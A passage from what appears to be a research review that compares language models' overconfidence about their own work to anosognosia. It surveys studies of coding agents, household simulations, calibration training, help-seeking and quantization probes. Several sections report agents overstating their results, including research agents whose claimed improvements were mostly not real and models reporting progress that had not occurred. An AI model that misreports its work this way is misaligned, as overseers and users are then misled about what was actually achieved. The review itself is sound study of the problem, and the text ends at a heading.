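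The falling estimates came from an assessor observing the work, while the agents doing it carried on. The estimates may have fallen because unfinished work looks like failing work, and the prompt also told the assessor to look for signs of confusion. Gemini's assessor was a partial exception to the pattern. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although the size of the fall in its confidence did not predict which tasks would fail.

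### Judging one's own work and another's

Kaddour's assessors ran on the same model as the agent but had no memory of doing the work. Their estimates are therefore closer to third-person judgements than to first-person ones, like those of a patient watching somebody else with the same paralysis. Even with this outside view, they overestimated the finished patches by 34 to 55 points, which suggests that overconfidence does not come only from the first-person view. An outside view might still reduce overconfidence, but the study has no first-person estimates for comparison.

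Barkan's agents judged their own work as they went along, and the Sonnet models among them became more confident, whereas Kaddour's observers became less confident. The difference could be due to judging as an agent rather than as an observer, the harder tasks, the different models or the prompt about signs of confusion.

Kaddour and colleagues also compared how models judged their own patches and another model's on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models may have rated GPT's patches higher because they were better, since GPT succeeded more often across the full 100 tasks, rather than because GPT favours its own work and Gemini favours GPT's.

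Under the perspective explanation, a model should give lower estimates for another model's patches and also be better at telling which of them work. GPT's AUROC was 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's, while Gemini's was 0.57 on its own and 0.55 on GPT's. Neither model did better on the other's patches, but 25 tasks are far too few to rule out an advantage. The two sets of patches also differed in quality, which confounds the comparison.

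### Asking for bugs

In another condition, Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to look for bugs and ways the patch could fail before giving its estimate. This reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The share of failing patches that assessors gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% with the ordinary prompt to 45% with this one.

In one case, a patch was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary assessor rated the one-line addition as sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The assessor that searched for bugs traced the data further, correctly found that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

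The lower estimates could reflect a uniform drop in confidence or better discrimination between patches that passed and patches that failed. To find out which, the researchers measured the drop separately for each group.

| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
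| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The only change in the GPT assessor's estimates was that they became more pessimistic. Rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula fitted to the known results brought them much closer to the actual success rates than the search for bugs did. The Gemini and Claude assessors seem to have gained some information from the search, though neither difference was statistically significant, and Claude's improvement only returned its AUROC to 0.64, its level before any work began.

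The same distinction appears in newer models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review finished code without knowing who wrote it. The models differed greatly in how much code they accepted but hardly at all in how well they told correct code from faulty code. They were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code, while the GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

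This was a demanding test because the reviewers saw a right and a wrong solution from the same author to the same request, so they could not do well just by recognising hard requests. In Barkan's and Kaddour's experiments, by contrast, a model could raise its AUROC by giving lower estimates to tasks that looked hard, without using any information about its own attempt.

Asking an agent to anticipate problems while it writes code has mixed effects. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 212 programming tasks in which the original human solution had introduced a defect that someone later repaired. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When the researchers described the defect, the models resolved it 91.2% of the time, so their difficulty was in noticing it. A prompt to anticipate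 problems raised Claude Opus 5's score by 11 points, but such prompts often made models worse at the original task. The human developers had also missed every one of these defects, so the standard is high.

### Agents that do research

Research gives an agent more ways to misjudge its work, because it has to choose an idea as well as carry it out. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave a GPT-5 agent five machine-learning problems from recent papers, without the papers' own solutions. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs. Based on the logs, the researchers list overconfidence in weak ideas among the causes of failure. The agent tended to settle on one approach early and then try minor variations of it. In more than 20 runs on one problem, every method took the same basic approach.

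The agents gave no probabilities, so the researchers inferred overconfidence from the logs and did not measure it. Even when told the central idea of the withheld solution, the agent usually failed to make it work, so poor ideas were probably not the main obstacle.

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) checked agents' claims in 119 research runs against the logged results and found that only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. The agents included recent models such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The logs came from the agents' own runs, so the evidence against many of the claims was available while they worked.

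Asking a second agent doesn't solve the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read a completed data analysis and predicted how often a repeat with slightly different reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual rate, at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they did not. The supervisor hedged rather than overclaiming, with most of its predictions between 30 and 70 out of 100.

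### Newer models in a simulated house

Barkan and Kaddour tested models from 2024 and 2025. The closest test of newer models uses household tasks in a simulated building. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated body that could, for example, fetch bread and eat it or put a key on a table. At each step, the model received a picture of the room and a list of the objects in view. It then reported which of the task's requirements it had met, whether its last action had made progress, and which requirements it expected to meet by the end.

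All eight models first expected almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the real result as they worked. Every model's judgement after the task was more accurate than its forecast before it. This looks more like emergent awareness than any result from the programming experiments does.

The models also stated how confident they were that each list of requirements was exactly right. The table compares this confidence before and after the 100 tasks. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the statements into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

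| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 points | 27.0 points | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 points | 13.7 points | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 points | 19.0 points | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 points | 9.2 points | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 points | 13.0 points | 0.80 | 0.81 |
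| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 points | 33.1 points | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 points | 35.4 points | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 points | 22.1 points | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The calibration error fell in all eight models, but the AUROC rose in only five. Some improvement is unsurprising, because before the task a model has to predict the outcomes of many uncertain actions, while afterwards it only has to describe what happened. The result is also easier to see than in programming, because an uneaten piece of bread appears in the picture, while code with a bug that only a hidden test can reveal looks like working code.

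After finishing, the models still tended to overestimate what they had achieved. Their reports of current progress became less accurate as the tasks went on, and in the later stages they overstated it by 10.6 to 22.0 points. They kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of the unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

Overconfidence therefore persists in the GPT-6 and Claude 5 families, but models do sometimes judge their chances better with experience. The household tasks are too different from SWE-bench to show that the newer models are better at judging themselves. The comparison included only one Gemini model, 3.8 Flash, so it provides no evidence about Gemini 4.

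### When the result contradicts the plan

The household experiment also comes close to testing the comparator explanation, which predicts that a model will report what it planned even when its context contains evidence that the action failed. Yang and colleagues sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work, for example by making the simulated body drop what it was holding. The model got no error message, but the change was usually visible in the next picture and list of objects.

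The models recognised real progress well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and often missed setbacks. In one case, the body dropped a piece of bread before eating it. The model inferred from the empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view on the floor and the body's hunger level had not changed. This error closely resembles that of a patient with anosognosia who intends to reach for the doctor's hand and believes that he has.

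Many of the other false reports have different explanations. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in the study, to sort them by cause. In 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports, the model had acted on the wrong object, such as an eggplant instead of bread. It may have misperceived the object. Other models counted opening a cupboard as progress because it might help them find something. This is more a disagreement about what "progress" means than a false belief about the room.

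The models also showed some sensitivity to their mistakes. When they kept the same forecast, their confidence in it rose less after a false report of progress than after a true one. The experiment also had no condition in which another program carried out the action, a control suggested by the rubber-hand study, so it can't show that the models' own plans were to blame.

Garikaparthi and colleagues describe similar errors in ResearchGym. One agent checked the log of its training run more than 55 times and kept seeing the same opening line. The run had stalled, but the agent carried on as if the run were progressing. In another run, however, an agent found three empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them without waiting for them to finish. An agent that reported its plan as the result would not have made this second mistake.

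In ordinary programming, agents often don't see that their work has failed. They tend to stop when their own tests pass, but *FeatureArc* (2026) reports that only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. When the researchers compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those that passed the agent's own tests passed the hidden ones, compared with 47.9% of those that failed the agent's own tests. An agent that reports success because its own tests passed is relying on poor evidence, which is closer to Frith's missing signals than to a faulty comparator.

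### Training agents to predict their own failure

A model's confidence could be inaccurate simply because nothing in its training rewarded accuracy. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks described in text. The agent stated its confidence at every step. After each attempt, the training gave every step a reward based on this formula:

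reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the agent will succeed in 20% of attempts like this one. If it always states 90%, its average reward is 0.35. If it states 20%, its average reward is 0.84, which is higher than for any other number. The formula therefore rewards honest estimates. Hathidara combined it with terms that kept the agent from always answering 0% or 100%.

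Four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12, without making the agent worse at the tasks. A control version, which rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format, brought no improvement.

Most of the drop came from learning how often the agent fails. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer.

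The trained agent learned a little more than that. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It had learned which tasks it tends to fail, and it recognised them sooner. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the agent showed no clear improvement in noticing that an attempt was going wrong. In a second set of text-based tasks, its ability to tell good attempts from bad improved in the first few steps, but the advantage then faded.

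Knowing which kinds of task one fails is closer to offline awareness than to emergent awareness, even if seeing a task prompts that knowledge. It would still help an agent decide what to attempt. Hathidara tested only small models, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-14B, improved less.

Developers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple curve that converted each model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure, which reduced the calibration error for every model and every kind of report. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its last action had made progress, the error fell from 20 points to 0.03. But the curve achieved this by giving nearly the same figure every time, because Gemini's original confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 on these judgements, where 0.5 is chance.

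Confidence estimates may be harder to improve in this way for programming tasks. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates an agent's confidence from its past experience, gained only a little on SWE-bench Verified. Failures there are mostly silent and hard to foresee, so past failures are of limited use in predicting new ones.

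## Do models hold back from tasks they say they can do?

Some models turn down tasks that they give themselves a good chance of completing, but a dislike of losses or an instruction to be careful can explain this even if the models have no knowledge that they fail to report. A patient who denies his paralysis may still avoid jobs that need two hands. A model would behave similarly if it stated a high chance of success and then declined the task, asked for help or handed it over. The statement and the choice should concern the same task, as they did in Moro's grasping experiment and in Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, in which models decided whether to accept paid work.

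### Nine contracts

Each model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers in a row. Every contract described a short Python task, paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for code that failed a test. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in the context, along with the model's profit so far, so the model could learn from its failures.

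To give every model an even chance, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved beforehand and 193 that none had solved, and used them to fill all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. A model would break even on average if it accepted every contract or declined every contract. A model that could always tell which tasks it would solve would accept half of them and earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

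By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Its average stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed well above the true figure of 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models. Every model was still overconfident at the end.

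Sonnet 3.5 looks a little like the patient who stays in bed while insisting that he can walk. It may have learned from its failures that it could do only half of the tasks, and acted on this without reporting it. Or it may have acted on the chances it stated but, like most people, cared more about losing a dollar than gaining one. A contractor who thinks she has a 70% chance of success can sensibly turn down the bet if a loss would hurt her enough.

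If many of a model's estimates are just above its threshold for accepting a task, a small fall in confidence will greatly reduce the number of tasks it accepts. Suppose a model accepts any contract it rates at 70% or higher, and it rates ten contracts at 71%, 72% and so on up to 80%. It accepts all ten. If every estimate then drops by six points, its average confidence falls from 75.5% to 69.5%, and it accepts only five.

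Sonnet 3.5's profits don't require hidden knowledge either. Declining contracts at random would have left its average profit at zero, so it must have disproportionately declined tasks it would have failed. But models' stated confidence already ranked the tasks better than chance, and a model can profit from such a ranking by declining the lowest-ranked tasks. Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to models accepting fewer contracts, because the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

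### Choices that follow the stated confidence

The researchers also checked whether the models' choices made sense given their stated confidence. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and found the confidence cut-off in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the choices.

They then used the cut-offs to calculate a utility function, *u*, which represents how much each level of wealth is worth to the model. A model whose stated confidence *p* is exactly at the cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

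*p* × *u*(wealth + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wealth − 1) = *u*(wealth)

For every model, utility rose with wealth, and losing a dollar mattered more than gaining one. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately as they would if they were maximising expected utility given the probabilities they stated. The models did poorly because those probabilities were too high.

This favours the loss-aversion explanation. If a model had unreported knowledge about particular tasks, it should sometimes decline a task it had rated highly and accept one it had rated lower. A single cut-off in its ratings would then predict its choices badly, but in the experiment there were few exceptions to the cut-off.

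The result is inconclusive, partly because some of it follows from the method. The formula implies that each extra dollar is worth (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the one before. That ratio is positive for any cut-off between 0% and 100%, so the calculated utility will always rise with wealth. It is also below 1 for any cut-off above 50%, so a high cut-off will always look like a dislike of losses. A model that had no aversion to losses, but gave "70%" for tasks it treated as even bets, would produce the same utility function. The cut-offs will also predict well for any model that accepts nearly everything. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off low enough to always predict "accept" will be right 95% of the time.

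The reply format may also have made the choices more consistent. The model wrote its estimate just before its decision, so the estimate may have primed the choice, as the questionnaire seems to have done in Kocielnik's sycophancy test.

A third possible explanation for the caution is the prompt, which instructed the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that turns down a task it gives a 65% chance of success may simply be following these instructions.

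Most of the models became less averse to risk once they had lost more than two dollars, accepting contracts at lower stated confidence than before. This is slight evidence against the idea that they learned more from failure than they reported. If failures had lowered their actual estimates more than their stated ones, they should have required higher stated confidence. However, only a model that keeps accepting contracts can lose that much, so these sequences may not be typical.

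### A lottery as a control

To separate a low estimate from a dislike of losses, a researcher would have to measure one of them independently. The following example is hypothetical. A model states a probability *p* of completing a task, gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. Its loss weight, *w*, is how much a lost dollar matters to it compared with a gained one. It should accept if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*wL*, or in other words if

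*p*/(1 − *p*) > *wL*/*G*

The left side is the odds of success. A stated probability of 70% gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33.

Suppose the model is indifferent between accepting and declining a task it gives itself a 70% chance of completing, when the gain and the loss are equal in size. If it acts on that 70%, it must weigh losses 2.33 times as heavily as gains (*w* = 2.33). If it weighs them equally (*w* = 1), it must be acting as if its chance were only 50%. The same choice is therefore consistent with an honest report from a model that weighs losses more heavily and with an inflated report from one that weighs them equally.

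Changing the stakes seems an obvious way to tell them apart, but it may not work. Suppose the model's choices reflect its stated odds multiplied by a constant discount, *d*. It then accepts if *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *wL*/*G*, which is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*w*/*d*) × (*L*/*G*)

No set of stakes will distinguish the two explanations, because only the ratio of *w* to *d* affects the choice, and here that ratio is 2.33 under both. If the gain doubles, both predict that the model will accept tasks it rates above 54%. If the loss doubles instead, both predict a cut-off of 82%.

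A lottery with known odds can measure *w*, the weight the model gives to losses relative to gains, separately from its confidence in its own ability. The researcher could offer the model a draw from a bag of 100 balls, say how many of them win, and use the same stakes. The draw doesn't depend on the model's ability, so its choices depend only on *w*. If the model is indifferent when 70 balls win, *w* is 2.33 and its report about the task was honest. If it is indifferent when 50 balls win, *w* is 1 and it has been treating a task that it rates at 70% as an even bet. Indifference at 60 balls would mean that *w* is 1.5 and that the model acts as if its chance on the task were 60%.

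Even a clear preference for the lottery over the task might only reflect a preference for known odds, which people often have and a model trained on their writing may share. Offering the model bets on something else with uncertain odds, such as whether another model's program will run, would help to check for this. If the model knows its limits, it should also discount its stated estimates most on the kinds of task where it is most overconfident. Discounting every estimate equally would show that the model acts more cautiously than it speaks, but not that it knows where its limits are.

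### Asking for help at a loss

The lottery would work only if the model's choices respond sensibly to odds and penalties, and many models' choices do not. The closest existing test is a numerical task in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The task gave seven open-weight models the chance of answering correctly alone, an expert's accuracy and the score penalty for asking the expert. The models chose the option with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

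When the researchers supplied both expected scores, the models picked the higher one 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their difficulty seems to have been combining the odds with the losses. A loss weight calculated from such choices would partly measure arithmetic errors, so a researcher using the lottery would first have to check that the model chooses consistently.

In the main experiment, the same models could answer each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions themselves or pay to use an expert's answer. You et al. estimated each model's confidence from a separate prompt that asked only for an answer, rather than from the confidence the model stated.

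All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. The models seem to act on some knowledge of their limits.

But they also asked when asking could not help. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one earned nothing. At the highest charge, 1.5 points, asking the expert left the model with −0.5 at best, so even a wrong answer of its own scored higher. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at least 16 asked more than half the time at this charge.

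Other changes had effects that are hard to explain by any weighing of the benefits of help against its drawbacks. Four of the seven models asked for help more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points, when a small charge of 0.1 points was introduced. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have made every model ask at least 42 percentage points more often, but the changes ranged from a fall of 4 to a rise of 6. Five models asked more often when the only change was a statement that the expert would reply after zero seconds.

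A request for help on a question the model could answer is therefore not necessarily a sign of hidden doubt. Mentioning a cost or a delay may simply draw attention to the option of asking. The requests would be evidence of unreported knowledge only if they fell mainly on questions the model would get wrong, even among questions for which it states the same confidence.

Training can improve these decisions without improving self-knowledge. When You and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the choice between answering and asking, the points lost through bad choices fell by 59% to 87%. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the match between their confidence and their accuracy. They had learned to make better use of the confidence they already had, but their choices became less consistent across conditions in which asking had the same expected score.

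The researchers also let eight models hand trivia questions over to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. An outside rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It compared the model's stated confidence, adjusted to match its real accuracy, with the value of handing over. But a rule that used only the model's average accuracy did just as well, so stated confidence on individual questions did not improve decisions about when to hand over.

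### Declining to answer

A model can also hold back by saying that it doesn't know. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, compared this choice with stated confidence in ten models. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ set between 0 and 100. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

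The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. Its decision to answer or decline was the one its stated confidence implied on only 19% of the questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

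These models expressed doubt and went ahead anyway, the opposite of what the comparison with reluctant patients would suggest. They were more like the patients who admit that they are paralysed but act as if they were not. The result also limits what the contracts experiment can show. Barkan's models followed a cut-off, but their prompt had urged them to decline and reminded them of their failures. Models may not apply a sensible cut-off without that encouragement, though the two studies also differed in their models and tasks.

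Newer models vary widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. When a model doesn't answer correctly, it has either guessed wrong or declined, and a separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of these cases in which it guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

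Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses. Differences in training probably explain much of the variation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests that don't penalize wrong answers give developers a reason to train models to attempt every question.

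A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. One declines exactly the 40 it would miss, so its rate is 0%. The other declines 95 at random and answers the remaining five, getting three right and two wrong. Its rate is about 2%, because it answered two of the 97 questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. The two rates are nearly the same, even though the second model can't tell which questions it would miss. Artificial Analysis's figures also don't include stated confidence, so they can't show whether a model would have said it knew the answer to a question it declined.

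### Separating doubt from a habit of refusing

A test can detect a habit of refusing by making refusal a bad choice. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) describes a test with several combinations of reward and penalty. In one, a correct answer to a four-option question earns eight points and a wrong answer loses one. A random guess then gains an average of 1.25 points, so if refusing earns nothing, a model that refuses is not responding to the rewards and penalties.

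Another way is to find out what the model would have answered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. They recorded each model's confidence both as the probability it assigned to its chosen option when answering and as a rating it gave in words. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline.

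Low confidence predicted which questions the models declined, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives the researchers considered, including the question's wording and topic. A trained habit of refusing certain topics would therefore not explain most of the declined questions. The researchers also controlled for general difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which may have made the models more cautious than usual.

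The researchers then altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was deciding whether to answer. Shifting them in a direction associated with high confidence made the model decline less often, and shifting them the other way made it decline more often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that something like confidence drives the choice. But the researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly favored an answer over declining with questions where it favored one only weakly. The direction may therefore partly represent how inclined the model is to decline, rather than the confidence that drives that inclination.

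*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up by Kumaran (2026), gives more direct evidence on whether models' choices differ from what they say. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that another decision was coming. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models that did not reason before answering and two sets of questions, the share of answers withheld ranged from 6% to 83%. In all eight combinations, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. How often a model withholds answers is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises its mistakes.

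A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. For numerical ratings, the typical difference in AUROC was 0.20. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. This counts against a split between denial in words and reluctance in action, because what these models said agreed with what they later did, and both were often wrong. A patient with the same pattern would say he could lift the tray and then try to lift it with both hands.

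The models' choices also seem to draw slightly on information missing from their reports. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong better than their stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. These probabilities also helped to predict which answers the models would withhold, even after Kumaran controlled for stated confidence. Typically, about 11% of the predictable variation in these decisions was linked to the probabilities alone, compared with 34% for the more informative of the two kinds of stated confidence. Most of the rest was common to both. In some combinations, the probabilities alone contributed close to nothing.

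## Can a model carry signs of a fault that it does not report?

Damage can leave a clear trace in a model's activations without the model reporting it. But nobody has yet shown a model using such a trace the way some patients use what they know of their paralysis. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) ran the most direct test in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. They damaged four models in a known way and asked the models whether anything had changed.

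### An artificial lesion

The damage was quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16, so quantization rounds nearly every weight. Developers do this to save memory, but it can make a model perform worse. Unlike doctors studying a stroke, the researchers knew exactly what had changed and still had the undamaged model for comparison.

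They used four models with publicly downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.) They compared each 16-bit original with 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which they made in several ways. Round-to-nearest (RTN) rounds each weight, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the harm from rounding.

Each version answered three questions about itself: whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Each question came in 240 forms, with the answer options in different orders, and the models answered every form three times. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the other, it first answered an ordinary question, so its context included some of its own writing, much as some patients have watched themselves on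 video.

The models failed in both conditions. Even the 16-bit originals could not describe their own state reliably, so only a difference between versions could be evidence that a model had detected the damage. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, but the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results varied greatly between quantization methods. Showing the models their own text did not consistently improve the results.

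### Traces in the activations and in the text

A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes new activations from the previous layer's. Izawa and colleagues gave the same 3,000 questions to the 16-bit version of each model and to 8-bit and 4-bit versions quantized with GPTQ. They then trained linear probes to identify the version from its activations at the end of the question.

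Before the first quantized layer, the probe's accuracy was at chance (33.3%). Immediately after that layer, it was right almost every time on questions not used in its training, and its accuracy stayed above 80% even in the last layers. A probe given only the overall size of the activations reached about 60% at best, while one given only their direction did as well as the full probe. This is probably because the rounding errors are fixed, so they push the activations the same way whatever the question.

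The models' writing contained almost no such trace. The researchers fed answers from all three versions into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on its activations as it read them. This probe was right just under 40% of the time. It did best on 4-bit text, identifying 47.6% of Gemma's 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of its 8-bit ones.

This helps to explain why seeing their own text did not help the models. A video of a motionless arm makes paralysis obvious, but a single answer from a quantized model usually looks normal. When the researchers trained the 16-bit models to recognise quantized writing, accuracy on single texts rose only to between 35% and 39%. The models needed other text to compare the damaged text with. When a model saw three answers to the same question, one from each version, it picked out the requested version 61% to 63% of the time. Most of the gain came from the 4-bit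 answers, which it identified more than 85% of the time.

### Teaching a model to state its bit-width

The researchers next trained the models to report the trace in their activations. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter had to work with the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions of a model. All three versions received identical text ending in a question about bit-width, but the correct answer depended on which version was running. An adapter that relied only on the text could be right just a third of the time.

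Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on wordings of the question not used in training. A control adapter trained on three identical 16-bit copies with three different labels never did better than chance, so the successful adapter must have been using the activations.

But the adapter had not learned to recognise quantization in general. When the researchers attached it to models quantized with AWQ or RTN, every 8-bit version reported that it was 16-bit. Accuracy fell sharply even when they kept GPTQ and changed only the group size (the number of weights that share one rounding scale). Training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not solve the problem. The adapter also made models more likely to report that they were modified or quantized, including the undamaged originals. Izawa and colleagues conclude that it had matched particular patterns of activations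 to particular labels.

### How much was there to notice?

A model's failure to report damage can be called anosognosia only if the damage caused a deficit. To check this, the researchers tested every version on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice academic questions. The table shows the original scores and how much they changed.

| Model | 16-bit score | Change with 8-bit GPTQ | Change with 4-bit GPTQ | Largest fall with any method |
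|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | +0.1 points | −0.3 points | 2.8 points (4-bit RTN) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | +0.1 points | −4.3 points | 6.5 points (4-bit RTN) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | −0.2 points | −2.8 points | 25.5 points (4-bit AWQ) |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1% | −0.1 points | −1.3 points | 43.3 points (4-bit RTN) |

*The GPTQ columns are for the group size of 128 used in the probe and adapter experiments.*

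The 8-bit GPTQ versions lost essentially no accuracy, so an 8-bit model that reports no problem with its abilities is not in denial, just as a patient whose arm works normally is not in denial when he says so. The 4-bit GPTQ versions lost at most 4.3 points, or about one extra mistake in 23 questions.

Some other versions were much worse. Gemma lost 18.8 points with 8-bit AWQ and 25.5 with 4-bit AWQ, and on a second test, which measured reasoning, it lost about 23 points with either. Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 points, but this is harder to interpret because the same version lost only 3.9 points on the reasoning test. These versions are the best cases for finding an unnoticed deficit, but the main self-report results average them with versions that had barely changed.

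Izawa and colleagues attribute the uneven answers of the 4-bit models to severe loss of performance rather than to awareness. The test scores don't fit this explanation well. Qwen3-8B, which reported quantization more often at 4 bits, lost an average of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro across the methods. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 15.7 points, but its reports hardly changed.

All three questions were also about the cause of the damage rather than its effects. A woman can know that her arm is weak without knowing which artery is blocked. In the same way, a model might detect that it makes more mistakes without being able to report that someone has rounded its weights. A model that correctly reports "4-bit" may also have no information about what it has lost.

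Asking a model how confident it is in its answers would be closer to what clinicians ask. Gemma's MMLU-Pro score fell from 65.2% to 39.7% with 4-bit AWQ. If stated confidence were 75% for both versions, overconfidence would rise from about 10 points to 35, and the self-reports would miss a real deficit. If stated confidence fell by about 25 points, the self-reports would reflect the damage, regardless of the model's answers about its bit-width.

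The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, which may also have affected the results. A model that could work through a few problems first might detect its own unusual errors, at least when the damage was severe. The researchers list the lack of reasoning as a limitation, along with the use of models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### A trace is not yet knowledge

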